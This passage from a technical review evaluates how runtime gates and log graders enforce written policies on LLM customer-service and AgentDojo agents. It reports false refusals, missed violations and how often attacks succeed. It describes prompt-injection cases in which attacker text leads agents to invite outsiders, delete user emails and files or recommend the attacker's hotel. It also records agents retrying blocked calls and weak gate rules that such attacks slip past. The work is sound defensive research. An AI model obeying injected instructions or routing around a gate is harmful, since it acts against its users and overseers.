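3. It must allow a request in a situation where the answer is known to be yes.

The last check catches a rule that refuses everything. NOMOS looks for some of the same faults by comparing lists of names, but a worked example can also expose a wrong value. A single example can still miss a faulty rule. In the front-door test, the known-good situation has a presence reading from a phone, so a rule that accepted presence readings only from phones would pass and then refuse a resident who pressed the door button.

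Six configurations of open-weight models each compiled five policies, and 28 of the 30 results passed on the first attempt. The other two lacked a mandatory condition, which the model added after seeing the error message. Zhan and colleagues then compared all 30 with reference policies and found them equivalent in meaning. This equivalence is stronger evidence of faithful translation than ActPlane's compilation rate, but the task was easier because the model received the list of permitted fields and a clear description of each rule. An operator compiling a new policy also won't have a reference version to compare it with.

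One of the models, Mistral Small 24B, compiled all five policies correctly on the first attempt. But when it had to apply the front-door policy itself, with the full text in its prompt, it unlocked the door in 106 of 120 cases where it should have refused.

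## Blocking calls as they happen compared with grading logged runs

The same compiled rule can block a tool call when the agent makes it, or grade a finished run by counting the calls in the log that it would have refused. The verdict on a given call may be the same either way, but only blocking changes the rest of the conversation.

The airline's confirmation rule, compiled as in NOMOS, requires a separate "yes" for every change to a booking. A customer wants to cancel reservations A and B and book a replacement for B. The agent lists both cancellations and gets a single "yes".

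| Event in the log | The rule as a grader | The rule as a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cancels A | Compliant | Allows the call |
| Agent cancels B | Violation, but B has already gone | Refuses the call, so B stays booked |
| Agent books the replacement, after a new "yes" | Compliant | May never get this far |

The grader judges the new booking in a database where B no longer exists. With the gate, B still exists, and the agent may ask for another "yes" or give up and transfer the customer to a human.

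### What each one can check

A gate can use only what has happened so far in the run, but it can also look up live records. A grader has the whole run, including the agent's later messages, so it can check rules that no tool-call gate can enforce, such as the ban on offering compensation nobody asked for. But it is limited to recorded facts, and the run's log does not include ToolGuard's database lookups, for example.

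Live records can also change between the check and the tool's action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on infrastructure tasks. In one, an agent is about to promote a validated data snapshot, and another program marks the validation as failed just before the promotion goes through. One check read the record first and then let the write proceed as a separate step. When the researchers forced harmful changes into the gap between the two steps, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. When changes arrived at random moments, at most 0.2% were unsafe. Putting the check's conditions into the database write itself prevented these errors, as long as they covered the hazard.

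A grader with only the agent's log would miss these cases too, because the log would show a valid snapshot followed by a promotion. The researchers' grader found them by reading the database's record of what each write had replaced.

Mistakes usually do more harm when a gate blocks calls as they happen than when a grader checks logged runs. A false refusal can leave a customer without a valid cancellation, while a false alarm in a log takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. If a gate misses a violation, the forbidden change goes through. A grader checks the log after the change has happened, so if it misses the violation, somebody can correct the rule and grade the same log again.

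### What happens after a refusal

NOMOS shows that replaying rules over logged runs can give a poor estimate of their effect in live use. When Yu and colleagues replayed the compiled rules over the ungated retail runs, the rules refused 151 of the 611 state-changing calls, leaving 460. With the gate running live, 582 such calls went through. On the airline tasks, the replay left 125 of 353 calls, close to the 116 that went through live. The retail gap is probably larger because most retail refusals were for a missing confirmation, which an agent can fix by asking the user, whereas it cannot make an ineligible airline cancellation eligible.

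A refusal can also lead the agent to do better work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a gate with rules in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from recorded ones. In one demonstration, a coding agent adds a search function to a web service and tries to publish the code. FORGE blocks the attempt because no security scanner has passed the latest edits. The agent runs the scanner, which finds that an attacker could slip database commands into a search. The agent fixes the flaw, scans again and publishes. A log of the same task without a gate would contain one violation, but it would not show whether the agent would have found and fixed the flaw after a refusal.

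Other agents retry the blocked call. Zheng, Long and colleagues took 1,839 blocked calls from four small open-weight models and varied the notice the model received. Conditions had changed in every case, so no retry was safe.

| Notice after the block | Models that tried again |
|---|---|
| The record's version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The record's version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
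| A condition has failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

The gate would still have to stop these retries. Larger models may react more sensibly, but a replay can't measure this because the agent never receives a notice. The replay of Cedar rules over medical runs had the same limitation.

### Why a correct result doesn't show compliance

FORGE was tested on a drug-safety system in which several agents work out whether a group of drugs is linked to a health problem. An agent needs a supervisor's approval before it may query the US drug regulator's label database. The system gave the correct answer in all 15 runs without FORGE and again in all 15 with it, so grading only the answers would have shown no difference. But it broke the approval rule in every run without FORGE, making 40 unauthorised queries, and had no violations with it.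 Agents whose queries FORGE blocked obtained approval and tried again, which raised the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

The customer-service benchmarks have the same weakness and can, for instance, pass a run in which the agent processes a return without asking. Of NOMOS's 456 ungated retail runs, 239 passed, and 52 of those contained at least one violation.

Yu and colleagues call a run that passes without breaking any checked clause a safe completion. Converted into counts, their results are:

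| | Runs | Passed | Safe, if each change needs its own "yes" | Safe, if one "yes" covers the announced changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 250 | 98 | 81 | 89 |
| Airline, NOMOS | 250 | 119 | 119 | 119 |
| Retail, no gate | 456 | 239 | 187 | 215 |
| Retail, NOMOS | 456 | 229 | 218 | 218 |

Judged by passes alone, the gate made retail results slightly worse. But it produced 31 more safe completions if each change needs its own "yes", or 3 more if one "yes" can cover several changes. More than half of the 52 flawed passes were flawed only under the stricter reading.

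The policy requires a "yes" before "any actions" that change the database, which could mean one "yes" per action or one for a list of actions. Yu and colleagues think the wording supports the stricter reading, which is also safer if the agent might add a change the customer never heard about. But a customer who has just approved two listed cancellations would probably be surprised that the second one broke the rules. A company has to choose a reading before it compiles the rule, because a gate and a grader that use different readings will give conflicting results when one "yes" covers several actions.

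Safe completion covers only the clauses the grader checks and excludes what the agent writes to the customer. The term also has no fixed meaning. Zheng, Long and colleagues use it for runs with a valid final outcome, even if another program produced that outcome, so their percentages can't be compared with those from NOMOS.

### Checking the grader

The grader in these experiments was a set of hand-written rules. To test it, Yu and colleagues drew 160 state-changing calls from the airline and retail logs, taking 30 that the grader had flagged and 50 that it had passed from each domain. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade each call given the conversation up to that point, once with the full policy and once with only the clauses that the grader covers. The model was not shown the grader's rules or verdicts.

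The two agreed on 50.0% of calls with the full policy and 51.6% with the covered clauses. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It was −0.01 and 0.02, so the two agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

Low agreement doesn't show that the grader is wrong, because the error could be on either side. Yu and colleagues reviewed the 77 disagreements on the covered clauses. For clauses about dates, cabins, payments and similar facts, they recomputed the right answer from the recorded tool results.

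| Cause of the disagreement | Calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model judge was wrong | 30 | It rejected seven cabin changes over flights already flown, when every flight was in the future |
| They differed on how much one "yes" covers | 24 | Two announced changes, one "yes" |
| They differed on how the agent must ask | 19 | The agent has to list the details before the "yes" |
| The grader missed a violation | 3 | A refund went to a card that had not paid for the order |
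| Unresolved | 1 | |

The judge therefore made ten times as many clear mistakes as the grader. Yu and colleagues count the 19 cases about how the agent asks as differences of interpretation, and explain that the grader doesn't check for a list because a program can't easily recognise one. But the policy plainly requires the list, so some of these cases may be violations that the grader can't detect.

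The audit has other limits. The team that built the grader also settled the disagreements, although it has published the individual cases. The team examined only the calls on which the grader and the judge disagreed, so a mistake that both made would have gone unnoticed. Since the sample deliberately included many flagged calls, the 50% doesn't estimate agreement over all calls. When given the full policy, the judge flagged 14 more calls under clauses that the grader doesn't cover, such as a change of destination. The grader's violation rates therefore measure compliance with only 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses.

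The three misses turned out to matter a great deal. All were in retail. One was the refund to the wrong card, and in the other two the agent exchanged an item for the identical item. Yu and colleagues added a rule for each of these clauses and graded all the retail runs again:

| Retail violation rate | Nine rules | Eleven rules |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 27.7% | 30.8% |
| NOMOS | 3.3% | 6.9% |

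The rate with the gate more than doubled. The compiled rules don't cover either clause, so the gate had let these calls through, and the original grader didn't cover the clauses either. The apparent improvement from the gate shrank from about eightfold to 4.5-fold, although the logged calls were the same. If one "yes" is allowed to cover several changes, the rates are 13.6% without the gate and 5.3% with it.

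### Attempted attacks and executed attacks

A log of proposed calls can make a gate look worse than it is. One AgentDojo attack on the Slack tasks tries to make the agent invite an outsider to the workspace, add them to a channel and then remove them. AgentDojo scores this attack by checking for these calls in the sequence the agent issued, because the final state may not show that the outsider was ever there. That sequence still includes any calls the gate refused.

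With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent and NOMOS as the gate, AgentDojo counted 11 of 105 attacked Slack runs as successful attacks, even though the gate had refused all three of the attack's calls in each of those 11 runs and the outsider never gained access. Llama had continued to the next call after each refusal. The other agent, gemma-4-26B, never issued all three calls, so AgentDojo counted no successful attacks against it behind the same gate.

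Across AgentDojo's four settings, the scorer flagged 21 of Llama's gated runs:

| Flagged runs | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 in Slack | The gate refused every call that the attacker wanted |
| 2 in office work | The conversation outgrew the model's context limit while the gate was refusing calls, and AgentDojo counts such a run as a success for the attacker |
| 6 in travel | The agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply, without needing a tool |
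| 2 in travel | A harmful call went through |

Yu and colleagues count only the last two as executed attacks. This is the right count for judging the gate, which cannot control the agent's replies. For the traveller, though, the six hotel recommendations were also successful attacks.

The flag can also miss real damage. In nine other office-work runs, the gate stopped the agent from emailing data to the attacker but let it delete the user's emails or files on the attacker's orders. AgentDojo recorded these attacks as failures because they had not reached their main goal.

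Palumbo and colleagues found the same scoring problem with FORGE. Besides AgentDojo's own attack success rate, they report a rate that counts an attack as failed if FORGE blocked all the calls that the attacker wanted. Unlike the NOMOS count, it keeps attacks that succeeded through the agent's reply, so the two are not comparable. They tested two policies with GPT-4o, in a set-up that repeats the user's request after every batch of tool results:

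| | AgentDojo's score | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Block important actions once the agent has read untrusted text | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Check whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The first policy looks safer by AgentDojo's score, while the second looks safer when counting attacks that took effect. Both differences are within the variation between repeated runs, so neither ranking is strong evidence that one policy is safer. Still, at such low rates, the choice of scoring rule can change which policy appears safer.

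Attempts should be counted separately from successes, to show whether the gate or the agent prevented the attack. On the banking tasks, gemma-4-26B issued a call with the attacker's account or password in 142 of 288 ungated runs and in 122 of 288 gated runs, where NOMOS refused every such call. The agent was almost as easy to fool with the gate as without it, so the zero success rate came from the gate. If the company later added a tool that no rule guards, the agent would probably misuse it.

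Grading a gated run for violations has the opposite problem. NOMOS's run logs contain only the calls that reached the tools, and refused calls go into a separate file, so an agent that tries five times to cancel an ineligible booking can still have a run log with no violations. That log is correct for counting harm done, but anyone who wants to know how the agent behaves also needs the file of refusals.

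### Why the enforced rules shouldn't do the grading

Like LeanGuard's 0% violation rate, a grade based on the gate's own rules only shows that the gate was switched on and working. NOMOS's retail runs show how much this can hide. Of the 40 violations found among the gated calls, only one was a call that the five enforced rules would refuse on replay. These are the results with each set of rules:

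| Rules used to grade the gated retail calls | Violations among 582 calls |
|---|---|
| The five that the gate enforced | about 1 |
| The original nine hand-written rules | 19 |
| Eleven hand-written rules | 40 |

The single call in the top row is odd because the live gate had allowed it. The replay presumably started from slightly different facts, so even a deterministic rule can return different results for the same call. Grading a run with its own rules is useful for finding such bugs, as long as nobody reports the result as compliance with the written policy.

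A grader with its own list of rules isn't fully independent if it shares code with the gate. Yu and colleagues used the same overly broad basic economy test in their compiled rules and in the grader. As a result, 10 of the 234 violations counted in the ungated airline runs were cabin changes that broke no other checked clause and were probably not violations. Without them, the rate would be 63.5% instead of 66.3%. The correction is small, but comparing the two sets of rules could not have revealed the mistake, because both contain it. It would be better for someone to write the grader from the written policy without seeing the compiled rules or their predicates.

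### When to block and when to grade

Blocking makes sense when an action is hard to undo, the rule is exact, and the facts needed to check it are available before the call. The ban on cancelling a partly flown trip meets all three conditions, and grading logged runs would catch a violation only after the booking was lost.

Grading suits rules that need the whole conversation or a judgement about wording, such as the ban on subjective recommendations. It also suits rules that nobody trusts yet, since a reviewer can discard false alarms before they affect a customer. AWS's log-only mode falls between the two approaches, because the gate checks calls against current records but doesn't block them. Since the agent never receives a refusal, only a trial with enforcement switched on can show whether it would recover from one.

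A company that blocks calls still needs to grade its logs, using rules from a different source than its blocking rules. The gate in the retail experiment recorded 208 refusals but did not flag the refunds that went to the wrong card.

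## How often compiled rules refuse permitted calls

A false refusal leaves no violation in the log, so finding one takes a separate effort, and few teams have made it. These are the closest figures for each system:

| System | Measure | Result | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | False refusals of permitted web tasks | 0 of 100 with GPT-4, about 8 of 100 with Llama 3.3 | Policies longer than six invented rules |
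| ShieldAgent | False alarms on recorded runs | 4.8% on average | Refusals of single calls |
| AgentSpec | Precision of o1's rules for a household robot | Probably 71%, but the published labels are unclear | Number of safe tasks wrongly stopped |
| Progent | Benign utility on AgentDojo banking | 79.2% without it, 62.5% with it | Whether each refusal was right |
| ToolGuard | Airline change tasks solved on all four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 26 without it, 5 with it | Whether each refusal was right |
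| PolicyGuard | The same | 13 of 26 without it, 15 with it | Whether each refusal was right |
| Decision Gate | Correct airline calls flagged | 1.4% by the code, 2 of 159 by the questions | False refusals in live runs |
| VeriGuard | Precision on web tasks | 91.3% | Effect of refusals on the agent's work |
| LeanGuard | Stops due only to rules stricter than the policy | 164 of 1,702 | Retail success without those rules |
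| Cedar, medical rules | Ordinary runs blocked | 30% to 58% | Which blocks were wrong |
| NOMOS | Refusals reviewed, and benign utility | At least 4 of 43 airline refusals wrong; 5 to 76 points of utility lost | False refusals in live runs |
| FORGE | Benign utility on AgentDojo | 83.7% without it, 62.5% or 33.2% with it | Utility with a policy that allows everything |
| ActPlane | Wrong interventions in compliant runs | 18 of 76, including warnings | Wrongful blocks alone |

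The rows are not comparable because GuardAgent's figure is a share of permitted tasks, while NOMOS's 4 of 43 is a share of refusals, which depends on how often the agent breaks the rules. The benchmarks and agents also differ.

Lost utility also differs from false refusals. Benign utility doesn't fall if a gate wrongly refuses a booking but the agent completes it another way, and it does fall if the gate correctly refuses something that a user reasonably wants but the written policy forbids.

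### NOMOS's audit of its refusals

In the first of two checks on the refusals, Yu and colleagues replayed the ungated runs through the compiled rules and their own hand-written reference rules. The reference rules refused all 228 calls that the compiled airline rules refused, so on this evidence the airline gate makes no false refusals. In retail, the reference rules also refused 153 of the 159 calls that the compiled rules refused, including all 151 that involved changes to data.

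For the second check, they took the refused calls from runs in which the ungated agent had solved its task. There were 43 such calls in the airline runs and 66 in retail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the full policy and the conversation up to each call, then judged whether the policy permitted it. It accepted 57 of the 109 calls that the gate would have refused:

| Why the judge and the gate disagreed | Airline | Retail | Was the refusal wrong? |
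|---|---|---|---|
| The customer gave one "yes" for several changes | 18 | 30 | Only if one "yes" may cover several changes |
| The agent changed only the cabin of a basic economy booking | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| The agent had not authenticated the customer | 0 | 6 | No |

The rule that wrongly refused the three cabin changes was behind 15 of the 43 airline refusals, and in all 15 the agent was trying to change only the cabin. The judge agreed with the gate on the other 12. In one of these, it had misread the basic economy clause in the same way, so that was a fourth false refusal. In the remaining 11, it objected to something the gate doesn't check, such as the price or the payment method.

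Counting those 11 refusals as correct overstates the gate's accuracy. NOMOS returns a message that basic economy flights cannot be modified, and it would still refuse the call if the agent corrected the price. While this rule is in force, no customer with a basic economy ticket can upgrade the cabin through the agent.

The compiled rule covers every use of the flight-change tool, including the cabin changes that the policy allows. In simplified form, it and a faithful rule look like this:

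```
compiled:  refuse update_reservation_flights
           if the cabin is basic economy

faithful:  refuse update_reservation_flights
           if the cabin is basic economy
           and the new flights differ from the old ones
```

The hand-written reference rule has the same fault, so replaying more calls against it could not have shown that these refusals were wrong. The judge's verdicts revealed the mistake because they were based on the prose policy, although the judge had been unreliable on dates and prices in the earlier audit of NOMOS's grader.

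Both rule sets also require a separate "yes" for each change, which is one reading of the confirmation clause. On that reading, at least 4 of the 43 airline refusals (9%) and none of the 66 retail refusals were wrong. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the wrong refusals rise to 22 of 43 (51%) in airline and 30 of 66 (45%) in retail. These additional wrong refusals do less harm than the cabin refusals because the agent can ask the customer again.

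These percentages come from replaying successful runs, so they don't cover all the refusals a live gate would make. In those runs, the compiled rules would have refused 72% of the calls to the flight-change tool, a rate too low for NOMOS's own screening to flag.

### What the rules cost on AgentDojo

Yu and colleagues also ran NOMOS on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, with no attacker present:

| Setting | Tasks | No gate | NOMOS | Change in points (95% interval) |
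|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 20 | 75.0% | 70.0% | −5.0 (−20.0 to +10.0) |
| Banking | 16 | 79.2% | 70.8% | −8.3 (−20.8 to +2.1) |
| Office work | 40 | 87.5% | 65.0% | −22.5 (−37.5 to −7.5) |
| Slack | 21 | 90.5% | 14.3% | −76.2 (−90.5 to −57.1) |

The losses on travel and banking could be chance, but those on office work and Slack are clearly real. When the team repeated the gated runs, they got 62.5% for office work and 14.3% again for Slack.

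The main cause is a rule that lets the agent act only on targets the user has named. Suppose a Slack user asks for a summary of the article Bob posted. The agent reads the channel, finds Bob's link and tries to open it, but the gate blocks the call because the user never typed the web address. If an attacker had planted a message telling the agent to open a different link, the gate would block that call for the same reason. Both addresses come from text the agent has read, and the rule uses no other information that could distinguish them.

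Slack tasks often depend on targets the agent finds by reading, while most banking tasks pay somebody the user has named or paid before. The gate's target rules still allowed 29 legitimate calls in the ordinary runs on Slack, travel and office work. Yu and colleagues suggest that an organisation can check how often its own tasks depend on targets found by reading, but they haven't tested whether this predicts the loss in a new setting.

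On the banking tasks, the gate may have made no false refusals, judged against the written policy. The agent completed 38 of 48 runs without the gate and 34 of 48 with it. The gate refused only three payments. Two were to the account printed in a bill, which the written policy forbids. The third was a refund the agent had mistakenly addressed to the user's own account. The rest of the drop in completions came from runs in which the gate refused nothing, so it was probably random variation.

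Travel, by contrast, had one clear false refusal, which was also the only refusal in its ordinary runs. A user asked the agent to "add an event", but the code that detects requested changes didn't recognise the verb "add".

Slack probably has both problems. To stop the Slack attacks, the compiler substituted a broader test that checks every target in the call. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this test goes beyond the original clauses. With it, benign utility fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, or from 12 tasks to 3. The Slack policy may therefore not have required some of the refusals behind that drop.

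The drop in benign utility also depends on the agent. With Llama-3.3-70B on banking, utility fell only from 37.5% to 35.4%. That agent completed fewer tasks even without the gate, so the gate had less successful work to interrupt.

Other defences also have drawbacks. AgentDojo's tool filter, in which a model chooses the available tools before each task, reduced banking utility to 58.3%. Progent lowered utility on the same tasks by 16.7 points, with an interval of −31.2 to −4.2 for the change. Repeating the user's request to the agent left utility at 83.3%, but 31.9% of attacks still succeeded.

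### Approvals that a benchmark can't supply

Yu and colleagues' first banking policy for AgentDojo required a separate confirmation before a change. In an AgentDojo task, the agent gets one instruction and cannot ask questions, so this requirement blocked legitimate work. They replaced it with a rule that the user's own messages must ask for the change.

They made this revision after looking at ordinary runs but not attacked ones, so they state that the 70.8% is not a result on unseen tasks. The revision suits the benchmark, but a real bank may well want the original clause. AgentDojo can't measure how often that clause would wrongly refuse a payment when the customer is available to answer.

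Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) confirm the limitation in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They found only one user message in each of 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs, and no approval tool among the 68 tools. The τ-bench logs, by contrast, have about seven user messages per run. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed the database.

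In their study of stale facts, Zheng, Long and colleagues cite the same work's finding that formal monitors fire on 29.3% of benign runs. Kekatos and colleagues wrote the monitors' five general rules by hand instead of compiling them, and each rule requires an earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending information out. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded GPT-4o runs through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules in temporal logic. At least one rule fired in 36 of 123 benign runs (interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

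No AgentDojo run contains an approval, so these rules fire every time the agent takes one of the listed actions. The 29.3% is therefore close to the share of ordinary tasks in which the agent does something that looks risky. The rate was 11.1% in travel and 79.2% in banking. It also ranged from 26.0% to 43.9% across four ways of sorting the tools into risk types.

The figure doesn't measure lost utility either, because no agent ran with these rules in force, so none could try to recover from a refusal. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rate too high to use the rules for blocking calls and recommend them only for selecting runs for human review.

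More specific rules fired less often. The general payment rule fired in 11 of 25 ordinary banking runs, while a version that fired only when the recipient was missing from the account's earlier records fired in 6. Across 700 ordinary banking runs pooled from many models, this change removed 75 false alarms. It works because many legitimate payments go to people the user has paid before, which is also why NOMOS interferes little with banking tasks.

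### One engine, two policies

A drop in benign utility could come from the policy or from the software that enforces it. Palumbo and colleagues provide a useful comparison, because they ran two policies on the same engine, FORGE, with GPT-4o as the agent. They ran 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks five times in each setup, with and without AgentDojo's option of repeating the user's request:

| Setup | Benign utility, request repeated | Benign utility, request not repeated |
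|---|---|---|
| No gate | 83.7% | 79.0% |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | 73.4% | 72.4% |
| FORGE, checking each action's request and target | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| FORGE, barring important actions after untrusted text | 33.2% | 32.2% |

Suppose a user asks the agent to read an email and then pay 50 to an account the user typed in. Under the stricter policy, the email counts as untrusted text, so the agent cannot make the payment after reading it. The other policy can allow the payment because the user requested it and supplied the account.

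Both FORGE rows use the same engine, so the engine can't explain the gap of about 29 points between them. The stricter policy also brought no clear security benefit. An operator who saw only the 33.2% might wrongly conclude that gates make agents useless.

The better policy still scored 21 points lower than no gate. That drop includes any effect of the engine itself, which could have been measured separately by running it with a policy that allows everything. Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service results suggest that the engine's effect is small. With Datalog versions of the τ²-bench policies, average success across three agents rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks.

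Most of the airline gain came from tasks where FORGE intervened. It refused at least one call in 33 combinations of airline task and agent, and average success in these was 31.1 points higher with FORGE than without it. Refusals therefore helped far more often than they hurt, although some may have been wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 68% of airline tasks on all four attempts with FORGE, compared with 76% without it. False refusals or chance could explain the drop.

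### Refusing because something changed

Rules can also refuse permitted calls when they guard against stale facts. A record might change between the check and the write, so a cautious developer can make the gate refuse whenever anything has changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues measured how many harmless changes such a gate would block.

In the task of promoting a validated data snapshot, the agent has read version 17 of the record when another program writes to the database. The researchers compared three checks at the moment of the promotion:

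| What the other program does | Refuse if anything has changed | Refuse if the record has a new version | Refuse if a safety condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks validation as failed (version 18) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updates an audit field (version 18) | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| Adds a note outside the record (still version 17) | Refuses | Allows | Allows |
| Harmless changes blocked, out of 1,600 | 100% | 80% | 0% |

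The last row covers sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation, such as restarting jobs and granting roles. The 80% rate follows from the test's design, because 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes gave the record a new version and the version check refused every one. A company's rate would depend on how often its records change in harmless ways.

A second experiment shows this dependence. Sixteen programs changed records at random moments while agents took 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. The version check wrongly blocked 4.8% of the agents' attempts when 10% of the programs' changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless. In the reported results, the condition check wrongly blocked no attempts at either share.

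This is a reason for compiled rules to name the specific facts that matter. The rule "refuse if the reservation record has changed" would block a cancellation just because somebody had corrected a phone number. "Refuse if the customer has flown a segment" would avoid that mistake. But the researchers wrote the conditions for all sixteen operations by hand, so the 0% doesn't show that a model could extract equally precise conditions from a written policy.

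## How often compiled rules let violations through

When Yu and colleagues replayed their ungated runs, the compiled airline rules missed 6 of the 234 calls that the hand-written reference rules refused (about 3%), and the compiled retail rules missed 37 of 190 (about 19%). The true shares are probably higher, because these figures exclude violations of clauses missing from both sets of rules. Such violations appear in the log, but a grader can recognise them only if its own rules cover the clause. Among other compilers, ToolGuard's mapper missed nearly a quarter of the relevant policy passages, and o1's AgentSpec rules missed 10 of 225 household hazards.

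The medical Cedar rules allow another rough estimate. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a retitled version of the study that supplied the medical policy, counted 117 of 300 ordinary runs with raw web requests as breaking at least one of its 23 hand-coded rules. Cedar blocked only 91 runs in this setup, although Mondl and colleagues say its block rate is consistently higher than the study's unsafe rate. If both counts cover the same runs, as the side-by-side comparison implies, Cedar allowed at least 26 that the hand-coded rules flagged. Some of the 26 may have been harmless, because the study also counts a run as unsafe when the agent can't supply a fact that a check needs.

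### Clauses that never became rules

With the NOMOS gate running live, 3 violations remained among the airline calls and 40 among the retail calls:

| Why the call went through | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| No rule on baggage charges | 3 | 0 |
| No rule on where refunds may go, or on exchanging an item for itself | 0 | 21 |
| No rule that the agent must look up the order first | 0 | 5 |
| Confirmation rule doesn't guard the tool that changes a customer's address | 0 | 13 |
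| Live gate allowed a call that the same rules refuse on replay | 0 | 1 |

Almost all of these are gaps in coverage. The model proposed rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. Some of the other sections may contain nothing that a gate could enforce, but the table lists enforceable clauses that the compiler left out.

The 13 address violations come from a single missing binding. The retail policy requires a "yes" before any action that updates the database, and lists "cancel, modify, return, exchange" in brackets. The model bound the rule to the six tools that do these things to orders but left out the one that edits the customer's profile, perhaps because of the bracketed list. Nine of the violations are calls to that tool. In the other four, the agent changed the profile and then used the same "yes" to change the address on an order. The reference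 rules counted that "yes" as already used, but the compiled rule had not checked the profile change, so it let the order change through.

Which gaps in the rules lead to violations depends on the agent. With Llama-3.3-70B, the same airline rules let through no baggage violations. Two of 28 changes still violated the policy, and both involved another missing rule, which would have made the agent look up the reservation first.

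Default-deny would not have stopped the 21 refund and exchange violations. The shop wants its agent to process refunds and exchanges, so an operator would permit those tools, and default-deny would not enforce the missing clauses, which set extra conditions on their use. A better remedy is to list every clause that has no rule and have a person decide whether it needs one. NOMOS logs the candidate rules it rejects, which helps with part of this list, but the log omits clauses for which the model proposed no rule.

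Yu and colleagues added the refund and exchange clauses to their grader after the audit exposed both gaps, but they don't report a run with the two rules in the gate. Adding the rules there would have cut the 40 retail violations to 19 at best.

### Clauses that a tool-call check can't enforce

Hong and colleagues asked how much of a policy ordinary program code could enforce. They went through three policies sentence by sentence, dropped statements that set no requirement for the agent, and sorted the rest. The last column here is reconstructed from their percentages:

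| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Enforceable by validating the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 51 | 42 (82%) | about 34 |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) | about 11 |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) | about 16 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) | about 61 (48%) |

A tool-call gate alone could not reach 74%. Hong and colleagues also allow fixed confirmation screens and prewritten replies, which replace part of what the agent says, in addition to checks on a call's arguments. Only five requirements, all medical, need rules about the order of events or the flow of information. That is encouraging for simple gates, but the sample is small. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety and found only seven with rules precise enough to verify. They also had a language model write the medical policy.

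Even when code could enforce a requirement, someone still has to write the rule. Hong and colleagues hand-coded 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements. One more was already in the benchmark's software, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

In the car results, with hand-written checks for 17 of the 18 requirements, CAR-bench's own policy score rated 97% of tasks as compliant, up from 83%. The remaining 3% may include grading errors, because the score relies partly on a model judge.

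The requirements that code couldn't enforce were of four kinds:

- **Style:** a medical assistant must stay neutral.
- **Invention:** the agent must not give information that came from neither the user nor the tools.
- **Procedure:** the agent must ask for the user's details before the trip details.
- **Common sense:** the agent must not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it.

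Some of these requirements become enforceable if the company changes them. It could enforce the booking procedure by giving each stage to a separate agent. For compensation, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user's response is exactly "compensation". This rule is precise, but it would refuse a customer who wrote "please reimburse me for the delay". The agent could also still offer money in a message, which the original clause forbids.

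Attacks can exploit this gap because they don't always need a tool. In the DTap tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. In the medical setting, five types of direct attack, including manipulated diagnoses and ignored allergies, succeeded in 21.4% to 37.0% of runs with LeanGuard.

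Hong and colleagues recommend model-based checks for requirements like these but didn't test any. Prewritten replies are more reliable where they fit, such as for a cancellation summary, but they can't handle a conversation about symptoms.

### Rules weaker than their clauses

A clause can have a rule and still go partly unenforced. The travel policy that Yu and colleagues wrote for AgentDojo lets the agent create a calendar event only with the title and participants that the user requested. In simplified form, the compiled rule is:

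```
refuse create_calendar_event
until the user has asked for some change
```

One user had asked the agent to send an email. The gate counted this as asking for a change, so it allowed the agent to create a calendar event when an attacker's text told it to. Another compilation of the same policy, by the same model, produced a rule for the calendar tool that compares the event's title with what the user had said. On replay, that rule blocks the attacker's event. Whether the attack succeeded therefore depended on random variation between compilations.

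The rule for the email deletion tool used the same weak predicate, although the clause behind it concerns whether the assistant itself had sent the email. In 8 of 560 attacked office-work runs, Llama deleted a total of 37 of the user's existing emails on an attacker's orders.

The code behind a predicate can also be too permissive. NOMOS treats a file as named by the user if its ID appears as a separate item in the user's message. A numbered list in the message therefore counts as naming files 1 and 2, and in two runs the agent deleted these files for an attacker. In another run, with gemma-4-26B as the agent, the gate blocked the deletion of file 11, which the user had requested. The agent then deleted file 1, which neither the user nor the attacker had mentioned.

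A person who reads the calendar rule beside its clause can see that the rule is too weak. The file-ID mistake is harder to find because it's in the predicate's code, which Corners Co. keeps private. Neither of NOMOS's automatic checks can help, since the structural check compares names and the replay tests for rules that refuse too much.

Tests with forbidden requests, like ToolGuard's, could expose both mistakes. In one such test, the user would ask for an email and the agent would propose a calendar event, which the gate should refuse. Yu and colleagues deliberately avoided generating tests, so it isn't known how many weak rules such tests would catch.

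### Rules that never fire

In the AgentDojo version of NOMOS, a rule can look correct and do nothing. This one, in simplified form, is from the travel and office-work compilations:

```
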